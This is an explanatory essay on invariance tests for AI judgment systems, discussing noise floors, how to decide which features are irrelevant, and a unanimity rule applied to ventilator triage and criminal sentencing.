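# Restricting AI invariance tests to features that all sources agree are irrelevant

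## What is an invariance test, and who decides which features are irrelevant?

An invariance test checks an AI system's judgment by changing a detail of a case that should make no difference and seeing whether the system's answer stays the same. Suppose a court uses a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) to advise on whether to release defendants on bail before trial. A tester tells the model that Mr Baker, aged 24, faces a felony charge of grand theft and has two earlier convictions, and the model recommends release. The tester then changes only the name, to Mr Turner, and the model recommends detention.

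The right answer is the same for both men, so at least one of the two recommendations is mistaken. We can tell this without knowing whether a man with this record ought to go free. The pair does not show which recommendation is wrong. The pair alone also does not show that the surname made the difference, since the model might have contradicted its first answer if asked about Mr Baker again.

Let f be the system, x the original case and T the perturbation, the change that the tester makes. If T alters only irrelevant features, a sound system should satisfy f(T(x)) = f(x). *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies this equation to legal AI and scores a model by the share of perturbed cases on which it holds. Calling T's changes irrelevant means that the correct answer, y, is the same for both cases, so y(T(x)) = y(x). If the system gives two different answers, at least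 one of them must be wrong. The tester can conclude this without knowing the correct answer, as long as it is the same for both cases.

### Checking judgments without an answer key

The main attraction of an invariance test is that it compares the system only with itself, so it needs no answer key. An ordinary accuracy test does need one, and for many judgments none exists. If a court jails a suspect, nobody can observe whether he would have offended again had he been free, and judges disagree about hard cases. Human verdicts can stand in for a key, but Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, object that careful human ratings are slow and expensive to collect and that AI-written responses increasingly contaminate online surveys. They also reject asking one language model to grade another's moral perception, because this presupposes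 the ability that the test is meant to measure.

The method also suits systems that may make better judgments than the people testing them. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) starts with chess, where programs already outplay every human. A novice cannot tell whether Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source engine, has evaluated a position correctly, but can see that rotating the board does not change either player's chances when there are no pawns and neither side can castle. In rare positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed Leela's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%.

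They then turned to law, using models that are now several generations old. In one experiment, they took 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and a classifier that predicted whether each involved a violation. When they reworded one fact at random, the prediction seldom flipped, and only when it had been close to even. When they reworded the fact to which the classifier gave most weight, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped. The number of failures a tester finds therefore depends a good deal on what the tester chooses to change.

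The other experiment concerned bail and used the records of 1,560 suspects, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected while investigating COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Fluri and his co-authors wrote ten variants of each record, five lighter and five heavier, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. For 78 suspects, or 5%, the model's answer moved in the wrong direction on at least one variant, in some cases becoming more favourable to bail after the researchers added a crime. Only ten of the 78 cases were reversals between yes and no; the others involved an answer of "undecided". The researchers attributed the low count to the small number of fields describing each suspect, which made it easy for the model to follow simple rules.

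This bail experiment is closely related to an invariance test and easy to confuse with one. It checks that a heavier criminal record, which is relevant to bail, never improves the defendant's outcome. An invariance test checks that changing an irrelevant feature does not change the outcome at all. It therefore requires people to agree that the feature should not count, whereas the directional check requires them to agree that the feature should count and in which direction.

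### What a pass and a failure can show

A program that denies bail to everybody passes every invariance test, because it always gives the same answer to T(x) as to x. *Judging by Appearances?* (2025) found something close to this when it audited bail decisions by models that read both images and text, comparing the results for Black and white men and women. The models treated the four groups roughly evenly, but in each group they refused bail to a large majority of the defendants who deserved it. On average, they expressed high confidence in about 68% of these wrongful refusals.

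Kilov and colleagues concede that their own benchmark has the same weakness, since a model that produced generic, template-like lists of moral considerations would score as perfectly stable. They call invariance necessary but not sufficient, and recommend occasionally checking the quality of the answers. Chen and colleagues add a second set of cases in which the answer should change, for instance because the defendant acted negligently and not on purpose. A program that always gives the same answer fails these cases. The basic score for them counts any change of answer, right or wrong, so Chen and colleagues also check whether the model picked the correct statute.

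A system can also fail an invariance test by chance, because language models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but answers can vary even at temperature zero, for reasons that outsiders can only guess at. A system's noise floor is how often its answer changes when someone submits the identical case again. Until testers know the noise floor, they can't tell whether a changed verdict is due to the feature they altered or to chance.

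On legal questions, models can often change their answers even when the question stays the same. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) drew 500 questions from US federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one, and put each question to three leading models of late 2024 twenty times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 contradicted itself on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A tester who compares only two answers would see fewer contradictions, because one differing answer in twenty was enough to count a question as unstable. The questions were also chosen to be hard.

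Other studies found a lower floor. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta used nine frontier models as graders and found that 2 to 9% of verdicts changed under trivial interference: plain repetition, a string of random characters in the instructions, or a swap in the order of two arguments. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that, on tasks where a model has to call a software tool, 0.7 to 2.7% of items changed on at least one rerun at temperature zero. An average can also hide large differences between questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models choose between pairs of answers, fifty times per pair. On average, 13.6% of the choices went against the model's own majority verdict, but the models gave the same verdict every time on roughly three questions in ten and split almost evenly on a few. (Yagubyan also shuffled the order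 of the two answers between trials, so some of this variation may be due to order rather than chance.) A tester therefore has to measure the floor for each system, ideally on the test cases themselves.

The simplest way to do so is to submit every original case twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, do this for AI systems that decide which of two answers is better, and subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change under the perturbation. If 12% of bail verdicts changed with the surname and 9% changed on plain repetition, the excess would be three percentage points. Lukassen et al. call the excess a bias only when its whole 95% confidence interval lies above five points, a margin they admit is a judgment call.

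Repeating the same question is sometimes too weak a comparison. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they reworded a sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1%. Rewording should not alter a diagnosis either, so the model plainly has a defect, but the experiment gives no evidence that the defect is specific to gender. A clear gender bias did remain under this stricter comparison when a model had to guess people's occupations from short biographies.

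### The irrelevance label and its four sources

Yang and colleagues say that they measure how sensitive a model is to a feature, not whether it should be sensitive. A patient's sex, for example, can bear on a diagnosis. Every invariance test depends on an earlier decision, the irrelevance label, that a given feature should make no difference to the judgment in a given kind of case. In the argument above, this label was the premise that y(T(x)) = y(x). Without that premise, a changed answer proves nothing, even if the change is far above the noise floor.

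A tester can be wrong to label a feature irrelevant. Suppose a tester decides that work and housing are irrelevant to bail, and submits two defendants who differ only in that one has a steady job and a fixed address. The program releases that defendant and detains the other. If a settled life makes a defendant more likely to turn up for trial, the program has judged well, but the test counts the difference as a fault. A developer who then retrains the program to remove the difference would make it worse. Paraphrase tests also depend on a judgment of irrelevance, since the tester assumes that the new wording means the same as the old. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand and still acknowledged that they might have missed some unsound ones.

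There are four obvious candidates for who should supply the labels. The first is the crowd, ordinary people who answer surveys. In a typical question from *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), respondents imagine that judges in Broward County, Florida, use a computer program to help decide on bail, and rate on a seven-point scale whether it is fair to use a certain piece of information. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked 576 people about ten of the inputs to COMPAS in this way. Of the 196 recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs, 71% called it unfair to use a defendant's education and behaviour at school, and 3% said the same of the current charges.

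Experts are people trained in ethics or in the field at hand. Kilov and colleagues had two experts confirm that the details added to a sample of moral vignettes were irrelevant, and by the thirtieth vignette the two had agreed in almost every case. In law, statutes and precedents determine what a court may consider. Chen and colleagues, working from criminal law, label a defendant's gender, ethnicity, wealth and education irrelevant to the verdict, but treat intent, the severity of the harm and voluntary surrender as relevant. Moral theories derive relevance from general principles. Luck egalitarianism holds that people should answer for their choices but not for circumstances they didn't choose, so a father's arrests are irrelevant to his son's bail. A utilitarian, who judges decisions by their consequences, would first ask whether such arrests predict new crimes.

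As that example suggests, the sources often disagree. A majority of the online workers thought five of the ten COMPAS inputs unfair to use, but Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that anti-discrimination law restricts none of the five. A single source can also give conflicting answers. Of the same workers, 62% thought it fair to use stability of employment and housing, and 29% thought it unfair. Most participants in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019) said that gender should not decide a sentence, but they generally judged a woman more deserving of leniency than an otherwise identical man.

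A cautious tester can respond by using only the features that every source labels irrelevant. Under this unanimity rule, inspired by the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, one dissenting source keeps a feature out of the test. The features that pass are the agreed features. Those that at least one source labels relevant and at least one labels irrelevant are contested, and the tester does not use them. Properly established agreement should make false labels rarer, though four sources can still share a mistake. A failure also becomes harder to dispute. If a program treats Mr Baker and Mr Turner differently, well beyond the noise floor, its developer cannot easily reply that surnames matter.

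The tester gives up coverage, the share of truly irrelevant features that the tests include. Fluri and colleagues made a similar trade-off by using mainly rules that always hold. They described this as choosing soundness over completeness, meaning that every violation found is a real fault but fewer faults are found. In the bail example, suppose employment is in truth irrelevant to release. A program that detains people for being out of work then treats them unjustly, but a test confined to agreed features will never detect this because the sources disagree about employment.

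## How can one tell that all sources agree a feature is irrelevant?

None of the four sources comes with features already labeled as irrelevant. A survey yields a spread of ratings, a statute may not mention the feature, and moral philosophers seldom write about features such as surnames. Before applying the unanimity rule, a tester has to derive an answer to the same question from each source. One workable procedure has five steps.

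1. Fix the decision task: who is deciding, what question, and from what information. "Recommend a prison term for a defendant convicted of assault, using the written facts of the case" is a task. "Treat defendants fairly" is too vague to be one.
2. List the candidate features and the values to swap, such as one surname for another.
3. Ask each source whether the swap should make a difference in that task, and record "relevant", "irrelevant" or "no verdict".
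4. Keep the feature only if all four answers are "irrelevant".
5. Write the pairs of cases, and check that the swap has not altered anything else that matters.

The first step is needed because a feature can matter to one question but not to a related one, or affect the two in opposite directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Police officers need less justification than private citizens for entering a home without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. The intruder's occupation therefore counts in his favour on the question of whether the entry was justified, and perhaps against him on the question of how bad an unjustified entry was.

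The second step limits the later steps, because a feature that nobody lists is never checked against the sources. For *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a team of legal experts listed features for testing AI models as criminal judges. The team started from an annotated collection of Chinese judgments and empirical research on courts, then added features that court records seldom mention, such as sexual orientation.

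### What counts as a verdict

Suppose a survey asks 100 people whether a defendant's wealth should affect his sentence, on a scale from −3 (much lighter) to +3 (much heavier), with 0 for no difference. The average is 0 if everyone answers 0, but it is also 0 if fifty people answer −3 because a rich man loses more by going to prison and fifty answer +3 because he had less excuse. In the second case, nobody in the sample thinks wealth is irrelevant. The tester should therefore count the neutral answers and require a minimum share of them, say 75%. The sample also has to be large enough to show that the wider population meets that minimum. If 80% of 200 respondents answer 0, the 95% confidence interval for the population runs from about 74% to 85%, so its lower end is just below the 75% minimum.

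Other surveys approach relevance indirectly. They show one group a case with a rich defendant and another group the same case with a poor one, then compare the sentences the two groups propose. A small survey can easily produce a statistically non-significant difference whatever people think, so such a result is not good evidence that they agree wealth is irrelevant. Suppose each group has 50 members, the proposed sentences have a standard deviation of 12 months, and the rich defendant gets three months more on average. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to +8 months, so the difference is not significant, but the data are compatible with the rich defendant getting an extra eight months in prison.

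An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first decides what difference would be too small to matter, perhaps two months either way, and declares the groups equivalent only if the confidence interval for the difference (by convention the 90% interval) lies within that margin. In the example, this interval extends about four months on each side of the estimate, so the survey could not have shown equivalence even if the two averages had been identical. The tester would need around 620 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when no true difference exists.

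Even an equivalence test compares only averages, so respondents split into two opposed camps of equal size would pass it. To detect such a split, the tester can show each respondent both versions and count how many propose the same sentence twice. But people who see both versions may guess the purpose and give whatever answer looks fair. What people say about a feature can also conflict with how they use it, as with gender in the sentencing study mentioned earlier. When the two conflict, a cautious tester would record "no verdict".

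With experts, the tester has to say in advance how many must agree, and agreement among a small panel is weak evidence. If 30% of criminal lawyers think a feature is relevant, two lawyers picked at random will both call it irrelevant 49% of the time, but ten will all do so only 3% of the time. Requiring all ten to agree also rejects some sound labels. If 5% of the profession would object to any label, a sound one passes a panel of ten only 60% of the time. Requiring nine out of ten raises this to 91%, but the feature that 30% of lawyers think is relevant would then pass 15% of the time.

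Actual panels can be much smaller. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) deliberately includes irrelevant details in its moral vignettes, and one independent expert in moral philosophy chose the best 12 of 30. The experts also have to judge whether the feature ought to count. More than 40 legal experts annotated the Chinese judgments that Hu and colleagues started from, but their job was to find the sentence that states, for example, the defendant's occupation, so their number doesn't settle whether occupation ought to count.

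The law can require, permit or forbid a court to consider a feature, or it can leave the feature unmentioned. A feature the court must consider is relevant, and a cautious tester would treat one it may consider as relevant too. A feature the court is forbidden to consider is irrelevant, even if it would be informative. For example, courts in many countries exclude some evidence that the police obtained illegally, even if it is reliable, and a judge who follows the rule gives that evidence no weight.

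A source's silence about a feature is harder to interpret. Anti-discrimination law restricts none of the five COMPAS inputs that most of the online workers called unfair, but that doesn't show whether the law treats them as relevant or irrelevant. Legislators may have left the matter to judges, or never thought about it. A tester who counted silence as a ban would be claiming agreement without evidence. But if only explicit bans counted, even trivial features such as shoelaces would not qualify as irrelevant, because no legislature has barred judges from considering them.

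A more useful question for a lawyer is whether a criminal sentence would survive appeal if the judge had openly given the feature as a reason for it. A sentence justified by the defendant's shoelaces plainly would not, although no statute mentions them, but one justified by a steady job may well survive. If a statute sets out a closed list of permitted factors, leaving a feature off the list amounts to banning it. If lawyers can't say whether the sentence would survive, the law is unsettled and the feature stays out of the test.

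Moral theories raise a different problem, because a feature can be morally relevant in itself, as evidence, or through its consequences. On a retributive theory, which holds that punishment should match what the offender deserves, the intent to harm matters in itself. To a utilitarian, the arrests of a defendant's father matter only as evidence, if at all. If the defendant is the only doctor in his village, that matters through its consequences, since his patients will suffer if he goes to prison.

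Almost any feature can matter to a utilitarian, because almost anything can have consequences. Even a surname would matter if jailing someone named Turner were likely to set off a riot among others with that name. Counting such remote possibilities would exclude nearly every feature from the tests. But if only intrinsic relevance counts, the utilitarian has to call everything except happiness and suffering irrelevant, including criminal intent.

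Utilitarians already distinguish between standards and guides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) defines a standard as a principle that explains why acts are right or wrong, and a guide as a principle that people should follow when deciding. For example, "buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market, but "have a diversified portfolio" is more useful to an investor. The tester should ask the utilitarian for a guide to what it would be best for judges to consider, given the files they work from. Allowing judges to weigh surnames would do harm and hardly any good, so the utilitarian can call surnames irrelevant.

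A feature that matters only as evidence still can't be labeled irrelevant, because the right answer can change with the evidence. But this kind of objection depends on a factual claim, which the tester can check. If the utilitarian considers the father's arrests only because they predict whether the son will reoffend, the tester can check whether they predict anything beyond what the son's own record shows.

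### Holism and the additive fallacy

The procedure so far treats a feature as either relevant or irrelevant to a task. Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of moral particularism (the view that moral judgment does not depend on general principles), gives a reason to doubt that a feature's relevance stays the same from case to case. According to his holism about reasons, a consideration that favours an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a funny remark. Its humour is often a reason to make it, but if the remark is also offensive, the humour may no longer count at all. A receptive audience enables the reason, and an overly sombre mood strengthens it.

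Features that look irrelevant can also become relevant. Kilov and colleagues (2025) observe that a passer-by who finds an injured person in the street attends to the injury and disregards the day of the week, the lighting and the person's clothes. This is normally right, but the day matters if the nearest clinic closes on Sundays, and the clothes matter if it is freezing.

*Moral Particularism and the Non-Flatness Requirement* (Tuck, 2025) recounts a long debate among philosophers over such examples. Roger Crisp objected that an extreme particularist cannot explain why causing serious harm matters so often while the fact that it is Tuesday never does. Mark Lance and Margaret Little answered that, given a rich enough story, the change from Tuesday to Wednesday or the colour of a shoelace could be decisive. They later added that a morally wise person still sees a deep difference between the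 colour of a shoelace and inflicting pain.

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, attacked a method that closely resembles an invariance test. James Rachels, its best-known user, described two men who each plan to drown a young cousin in the bath. Smith drowns his cousin, while Jones finds his already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Most people see no moral difference between the two, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

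Kagan replied that this conclusion rests on a hidden assumption: that a factor which matters at all will make a difference in every pair of cases that differ in that factor alone. The assumption would hold if the moral status of an act, S, were a sum of separate contributions,

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a factor and each w its fixed weight. Changing x₁ would then change S by the same amount whatever the other factors were. But why, Kagan asked, should the factors add and not, say, multiply? If S contains the product x₁x₂, changing x₁ makes no difference to that product whenever x₂ is zero. He also pointed out that one can construct another pair, as well matched as Rachels's, in which killing seems far worse than letting die. If one pair could settle the general question, the two together would prove that killing both is and is not worse.

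Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, defends additivity against this attack by arguing that the fault lies in a naive version of it. His example is a view inspired by Kant, that happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when he is vicious. Naive additivity rules this view out because it treats the value of two facts together as the sum of their separate values. But it also has the absurd implication that every fact has a value of zero, because a fact X combined with itself is still just X, so v(X) = v(X) + v(X). Brown's corrected definition avoids counting overlapping facts twice and is compatible with the Kantian view. The correction changes little for a tester, because happiness can still raise the value in one pair of cases and lower it in another, so neither pair shows what happiness contributes in general.

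A single invariance test is compatible with Kagan's argument, because the claim that y(T(x)) = y(x) concerns one pair of cases and can be true of that pair even if the feature matters elsewhere. But if his argument is right, a tester who finds that people treat both defendants in one pair alike cannot conclude that the feature is irrelevant in every other case. Test results are limited in the same way, since a model that ignores a defendant's occupation in a theft case may still react to it in a fraud case.

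### Agreeing on a feature, a task or a pair

The sources could agree that a feature is irrelevant everywhere, within one task, or only in one pair of cases. Holism makes the first kind of agreement very hard to defend. The third is the safest but hardly practical on a large scale. Hu and colleagues generated 177,100 different sets of case facts, and nobody could survey a crowd, convene a panel and consult the law on each of them.

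Sources can agree that a feature is irrelevant within a task if the label allows for exceptions. Dancy himself suggests that some considerations have a default status. Pain, for example, is bad by default, so when a pain is not bad, something has to explain why. An irrelevance label can work the same way. In bail decisions, a surname is irrelevant unless something in the file explains why it matters, for instance that the defendant gave the police a false name. The person who checks the pairs in the fifth step can then look for such an explanation instead of judging each case from scratch.

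Whether a tester could list all the exceptions beforehand depends on an unsettled dispute. Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, reply to Dancy that even if reasons vary with context, they may vary according to rules. If they do, a checklist could in principle capture the exceptions; otherwise, somebody has to read the cases, or at least a sample of them. A reader who finds no exceptions in 300 randomly chosen pairs can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the pairs are exceptions, assuming he would recognise one.

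Reading the pairs also helps to catch swaps that change more than they appear to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scott Hill has objected that the two cases in Rachels's example differ in more than the killing. Jones could either kill his cousin or let him die, but Smith could not merely let his cousin die, because the cousin was not yet drowning.

Particularists seem to threaten the whole strategy because they must say that any feature, even a surname, could matter in some case. Under the unanimity rule, nothing would then be left to test. If a tester excluded particularism on the ground that it is a view about principles and not a theory that delivers verdicts, the remaining agreement would be worth little because it would depend on leaving out the dissenters.

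It is better to ask whether all sources agree that the feature is irrelevant in a particular case. Holism is a claim about what is possible, and it allows that some considerations may in fact work the same way in every case. A particularist can read the files on Mr Baker and Mr Turner, find nothing in them that would make a surname matter, and agree that the two men should receive the same recommendation. Tuck defends judgments of this kind. He argues that nobody can know the general structure of morality, but that a person making a decision needs to know only its "local shape", the reasons present in the situation at hand. Cullity (2002), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, discusses a weak form of particularism on which some considerations vary between counting for and against an act while others always count the same way. Somebody who extended this to features that never count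 could agree in advance to label a few features irrelevant.

The system under test receives only the case file, so the standard is what a judge with only that file ought to recommend. This holds even if, as a particularist might object, a real case contains far more than its file. Short files make agreement easier because they contain fewer facts that could make a surname relevant, but they are also less like the cases that courts decide.

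If particularists are among the sources, the tester can therefore still use pairs of cases but cannot permanently label a feature irrelevant. Particularists can accept that occupation makes no difference between two particular defendants, and can treat it as irrelevant by default in similar cases. But they will not accept that it is irrelevant to sentencing in general, and occupation is a good example of why they are right.

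### A defendant's occupation in two trials

Suppose a man has been convicted of assault after a bar fight, and the task is to recommend a prison term from the written facts. The tester proposes to change his occupation from warehouse worker to delivery driver. In a large survey, 85% of people say this should make no difference, and nine of ten criminal lawyers agree. Lawyers are also confident that no appeal court would accept his job as a driver as a reason to add six months. A retributivist looks at the injury and the intent, which are the same in both versions. A utilitarian has no reason to think that a driver is more dangerous than a warehouse worker, or that his absence will hurt more people. All four verdicts are "irrelevant", so the swap passes.

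Changing the warehouse worker into a surgeon is riskier. The utilitarian may point to the patients whose operations the hospital will cancel, and part of the crowd may feel that a surgeon should know better. The tester can therefore label only particular swaps as irrelevant, not every change of occupation.

Even the safe swap can fail at the fifth step. If the victim was a customer on the defendant's delivery round, changing the defendant's job also changes his relationship to the victim. If the defendant used a crowbar from the warehouse, making him a driver may suggest that he brought a weapon to the bar. The tester has to discard or rewrite these pairs.

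In the second trial, the defendant is a planning officer who took money to approve a building. Making him a warehouse worker removes his power to approve it, so there may no longer be a crime. Swapping one official post for another can matter too, since a corrupt judge can do more damage than a corrupt parking clerk. Because Chinese law can make a factor relevant to particular crimes, Hu and colleagues excluded some crimes from the tests of some factors when they prepared their cases. Their example is the defendant's occupation in cases of accepting bribes. Under the unanimity rule, the swap is excluded if the law treats occupation as relevant, even if the crowd does not.

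A tester who applied one label to both trials would penalise good judgment. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test pairs concern bribery, and the new occupation calls for a different sentence in each. A system that sentenced every defendant correctly would fail all 100, a failure rate of 10%.

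## Which features survive when all four sources are consulted?

Published surveys, guidelines and laws supply many of the verdicts that the unanimity rule needs for three kinds of decision: which of two patients should get the only ventilator, how long a convicted defendant should spend in prison, and whom a self-driving car should hit when a crash is unavoidable. Where nobody has published a verdict, the tester has to infer one from a source's general principles, and the tables mark each such inference with an asterisk. "Divided" means that people, guidelines or theories within one source disagree, and "unsettled" means that the source gives no clear answer. Either one keeps a feature out of the tests.

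### Ventilator triage

In *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022) report two surveys of the UK public from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. In June 2020 they asked 525 people to type in five features that a doctor should consider when there are too few ventilators, and five that it would be wrong to consider. Among the features to consider, 81% named age, 73% general health and 72% the prospect of recovery. The features people most often wanted doctors to ignore were race (56%), gender (45%) and economic status (41%).

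Age also appeared on the second list, where 19% named it. The 81% is probably too high, because the instructions used age as their example. It is also unclear how many of these people cared about age itself, since 64% of their explanations were medical, such as life expectancy or the chance of recovery. Someone who uses age to estimate prognosis might call it irrelevant in a file that already states the prognosis.

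Open questions of this kind are a poor way to show that a feature is irrelevant, because people don't think of every feature that matters. Only 3% of the June respondents mentioned pregnancy, but when Chan and colleagues asked 505 other people about it directly that winter, 86% said it should count in a patient's favour.

This second survey comes close to what a tester needs. Respondents rated 30 features from −3 (count strongly against the patient) to +3 (count strongly in favour), with 0 for no difference. At least 60% chose 0 for each of eight features: being female, belonging to a minority race, being a celebrity, being a politician, past contributions to society, likely future contributions, a record of non-violent crime, and mental health problems.

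Eight features would therefore pass under a simple majority, but fewer pass under a stricter minimum. Chan and colleagues report a neutral share above 75% for being female, belonging to a minority race, being a celebrity and being a politician. (With 505 respondents, the observed share must be at least about 79% for the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 75%.) Neither kind of contribution reaches 75%, since 28% of people would favour a patient for past contributions and 31% for future ones.

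The average ratings would have misled a tester in both directions. Low quality of life after treatment averaged 0.03, which suggests indifference, but 59% of respondents wanted it to count for or against the patient. Belonging to a minority race averaged 0.40, significantly above zero, although more than three-quarters of respondents chose 0. The rest must mostly have favoured the minority patient, by more than one and a half points on average.

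For clinical expertise, Chan and colleagues use the April 2020 guidance from the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' professional body. Under this guidance, doctors should seek the greatest medical benefit and consider the patient's chance of survival, prospect of recovery, other illnesses, frailty, wishes and status as an essential worker. Age and disability should not count in themselves. Chan and colleagues interpret the BMA's principle that "everyone matters equally" as also ruling out race, gender and economic status.

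Experts elsewhere disagreed with parts of this. When two patients would benefit equally, Australia's health department gave priority to people with dependants, to vulnerable groups and to frontline medical workers. A panel of American critical-care specialists gave it to children and pregnant women, because saving them would probably save more years of life.

Equality law gives clear answers on only a few traits. Great Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids hospitals from treating a patient worse because of race, sex or religion. It allows them to treat patients differently by age if this is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, and to treat disabled people more favourably than others. Applying these rules to ventilator allocation is an inference.

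The moral theories in the table are utilitarianism, luck egalitarianism, theories that reward desert, and the "fair innings" argument, which holds that everyone is entitled to a certain span of life and that those who have not yet had it take priority.

| Feature changed | Crowd | Experts | Law | Moral theories | Test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order in which the file lists the patients | Irrelevant* | Irrelevant* | Irrelevant* | Irrelevant* | Yes |
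| Surname, same apparent background | Irrelevant* | Irrelevant* | Irrelevant* | Irrelevant* | Yes |
| Race | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant* | Irrelevant* | Yes |
| Sex | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant* | Irrelevant* | Yes |
| Fame | Irrelevant | Irrelevant* | Irrelevant* | Irrelevant* | Yes |
| Wealth | Irrelevant* | Irrelevant | Irrelevant* | Irrelevant* | Yes, once a survey confirms it |
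| Age | Divided | Divided | Divided* | Relevant | No |
| Disability | Divided | Irrelevant | Divided* | Divided* | No |
| Having dependants | Relevant | Divided | Unsettled* | Relevant* | No |
| Being a health worker | Relevant | Relevant | Unsettled* | Relevant* | No |
| Past contribution to society | Divided | Irrelevant* | Unsettled* | Relevant | No |
| Being to blame for the infection | Divided | Irrelevant* | Unsettled* | Relevant* | No |
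| Record of violent crime | Divided | Irrelevant* | Unsettled* | Divided* | No |

The public's answers alone exclude all seven features that fail, whereas the clinical guidance alone would exclude only age, dependants and being a health worker. Moral theories would exclude the same seven, but mostly by inference, and partly because one dissenting theory is enough to exclude a feature.

Some features pass only under certain conditions. Women and men survive COVID-19 at different rates, so sex is irrelevant only if the file gives each patient's own prognosis. Fame passes, but being a politician is riskier to treat as irrelevant, despite its neutral ratings, because a hospital might reasonably regard the health minister as an essential worker. Race passes because none of the four theories gives it weight when two patients are otherwise alike. A theory on which hospitals should make up for past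 injustice could favour the minority patient, as some respondents evidently did. The tester therefore has to publish the list of theories along with the results.

Wealth has the weakest support of the six features. In the open survey, 41% of respondents said that doctors should ignore economic status, 5% said that doctors should consider it, and the rest didn't mention it. The second survey asked about celebrities and politicians instead of rich and poor patients.

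Disability fails because only 43% of the public rated it neutral, even though the BMA forbids doctors to count it and the law restricts counting it against a patient. Another 37% would favour the disabled patient and 20% the other one. Hardly anybody would defend a program that always put disabled patients last, but it could pass every test that the unanimity rule allows.

These ratings could also change. Chan and colleagues note that people answered the second survey between two waves of the pandemic, when hospitals seemed to have room, and without hearing arguments for or against any feature. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people had to choose between two patients and slightly preferred those without a disability. Someone who rates disability as neutral may therefore still show a preference when forced to choose.

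### Criminal sentencing

Suppose the task is to recommend a prison term from the written facts of a case. The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct look like a ready-made list of features that experts consider irrelevant. Senior judges from several countries drew up the principles, which date from 2002. The UN's Economic and Social Council recognised them in 2006 and invited states to encourage their judges to take them into account (United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, 2018), but they are not binding by themselves.

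The equality passage that the International Commission of Jurists reproduces in *The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct* treats as irrelevant a person's age, sex, disability and sexual orientation, their race, colour, caste, religion and national origin, and whether they are married, rich or socially prominent. The list is open-ended, since it closes with "other like causes".

However, the principles govern how judges treat people in court, and a judge can give a boy of 17 a shorter sentence than a man of 40 without being prejudiced against the man. According to a summary in the Atlas of Torture, a collection of human-rights documents, judges should consider everyone in court "without unjustified differentiation", which allows differences that have a good reason. A tester would therefore be wrong to read the list as a ban on considering age at all.

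The clearest legal statement used to be policy statement 5H1.10 in the US sentencing guidelines, which federal judges use to calculate a range of prison terms. It covered race, sex, national origin, creed, religion and socio-economic status: "These factors are not relevant in the determination of a sentence." The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, deleted it effective 1 November 2025, along with every other policy statement on offenders' personal characteristics. The text now appears in the Commission's *Compilation of Deleted Departure Provisions* (2025).

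The Commission did not intend the amendment to make race or sex relevant to sentencing. It described the amendment as outcome neutral and explained that judges had largely stopped using this part of the manual after the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. But the replacement text, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Introduction, Authority, and General Application Principles* (2025), is narrower, covering only the guideline range. The range is neutral as to race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status, and generally does not reflect education, employment record or family ties. Congress imposed these limits on the Commission, and they "do not apply to the sentencing court". The judge calculates the range, then considers the defendant's history and characteristics, using the fullest information possible.

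A cautious tester treats anything a court may consider as relevant, and so leaves education, employment, family ties and a deprived childhood out of the test. Wealth is unsettled, because the general permission seems to cover it and the statement that excluded it no longer applies. Race is still irrelevant, but now on constitutional grounds. In Buck v. Davis (2017), the Supreme Court called it patently unconstitutional to argue that a defendant is dangerous because of his race.

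The deleted statements are still a useful model for writing a label with exceptions. They described education, employment and family ties as "not ordinarily relevant", meaning a judge could depart from the range because of them only in exceptional cases. For family ties, the judge had to find, among other things, that the family would lose essential care or support that nobody else could reasonably replace. Hardship alone was not enough, since most prison terms cause the family some. The label was weaker for age even then. The Commission accepted that age could justify a shorter sentence, because young people are more impulsive and easier to rehabilitate, and because offending declines with age.

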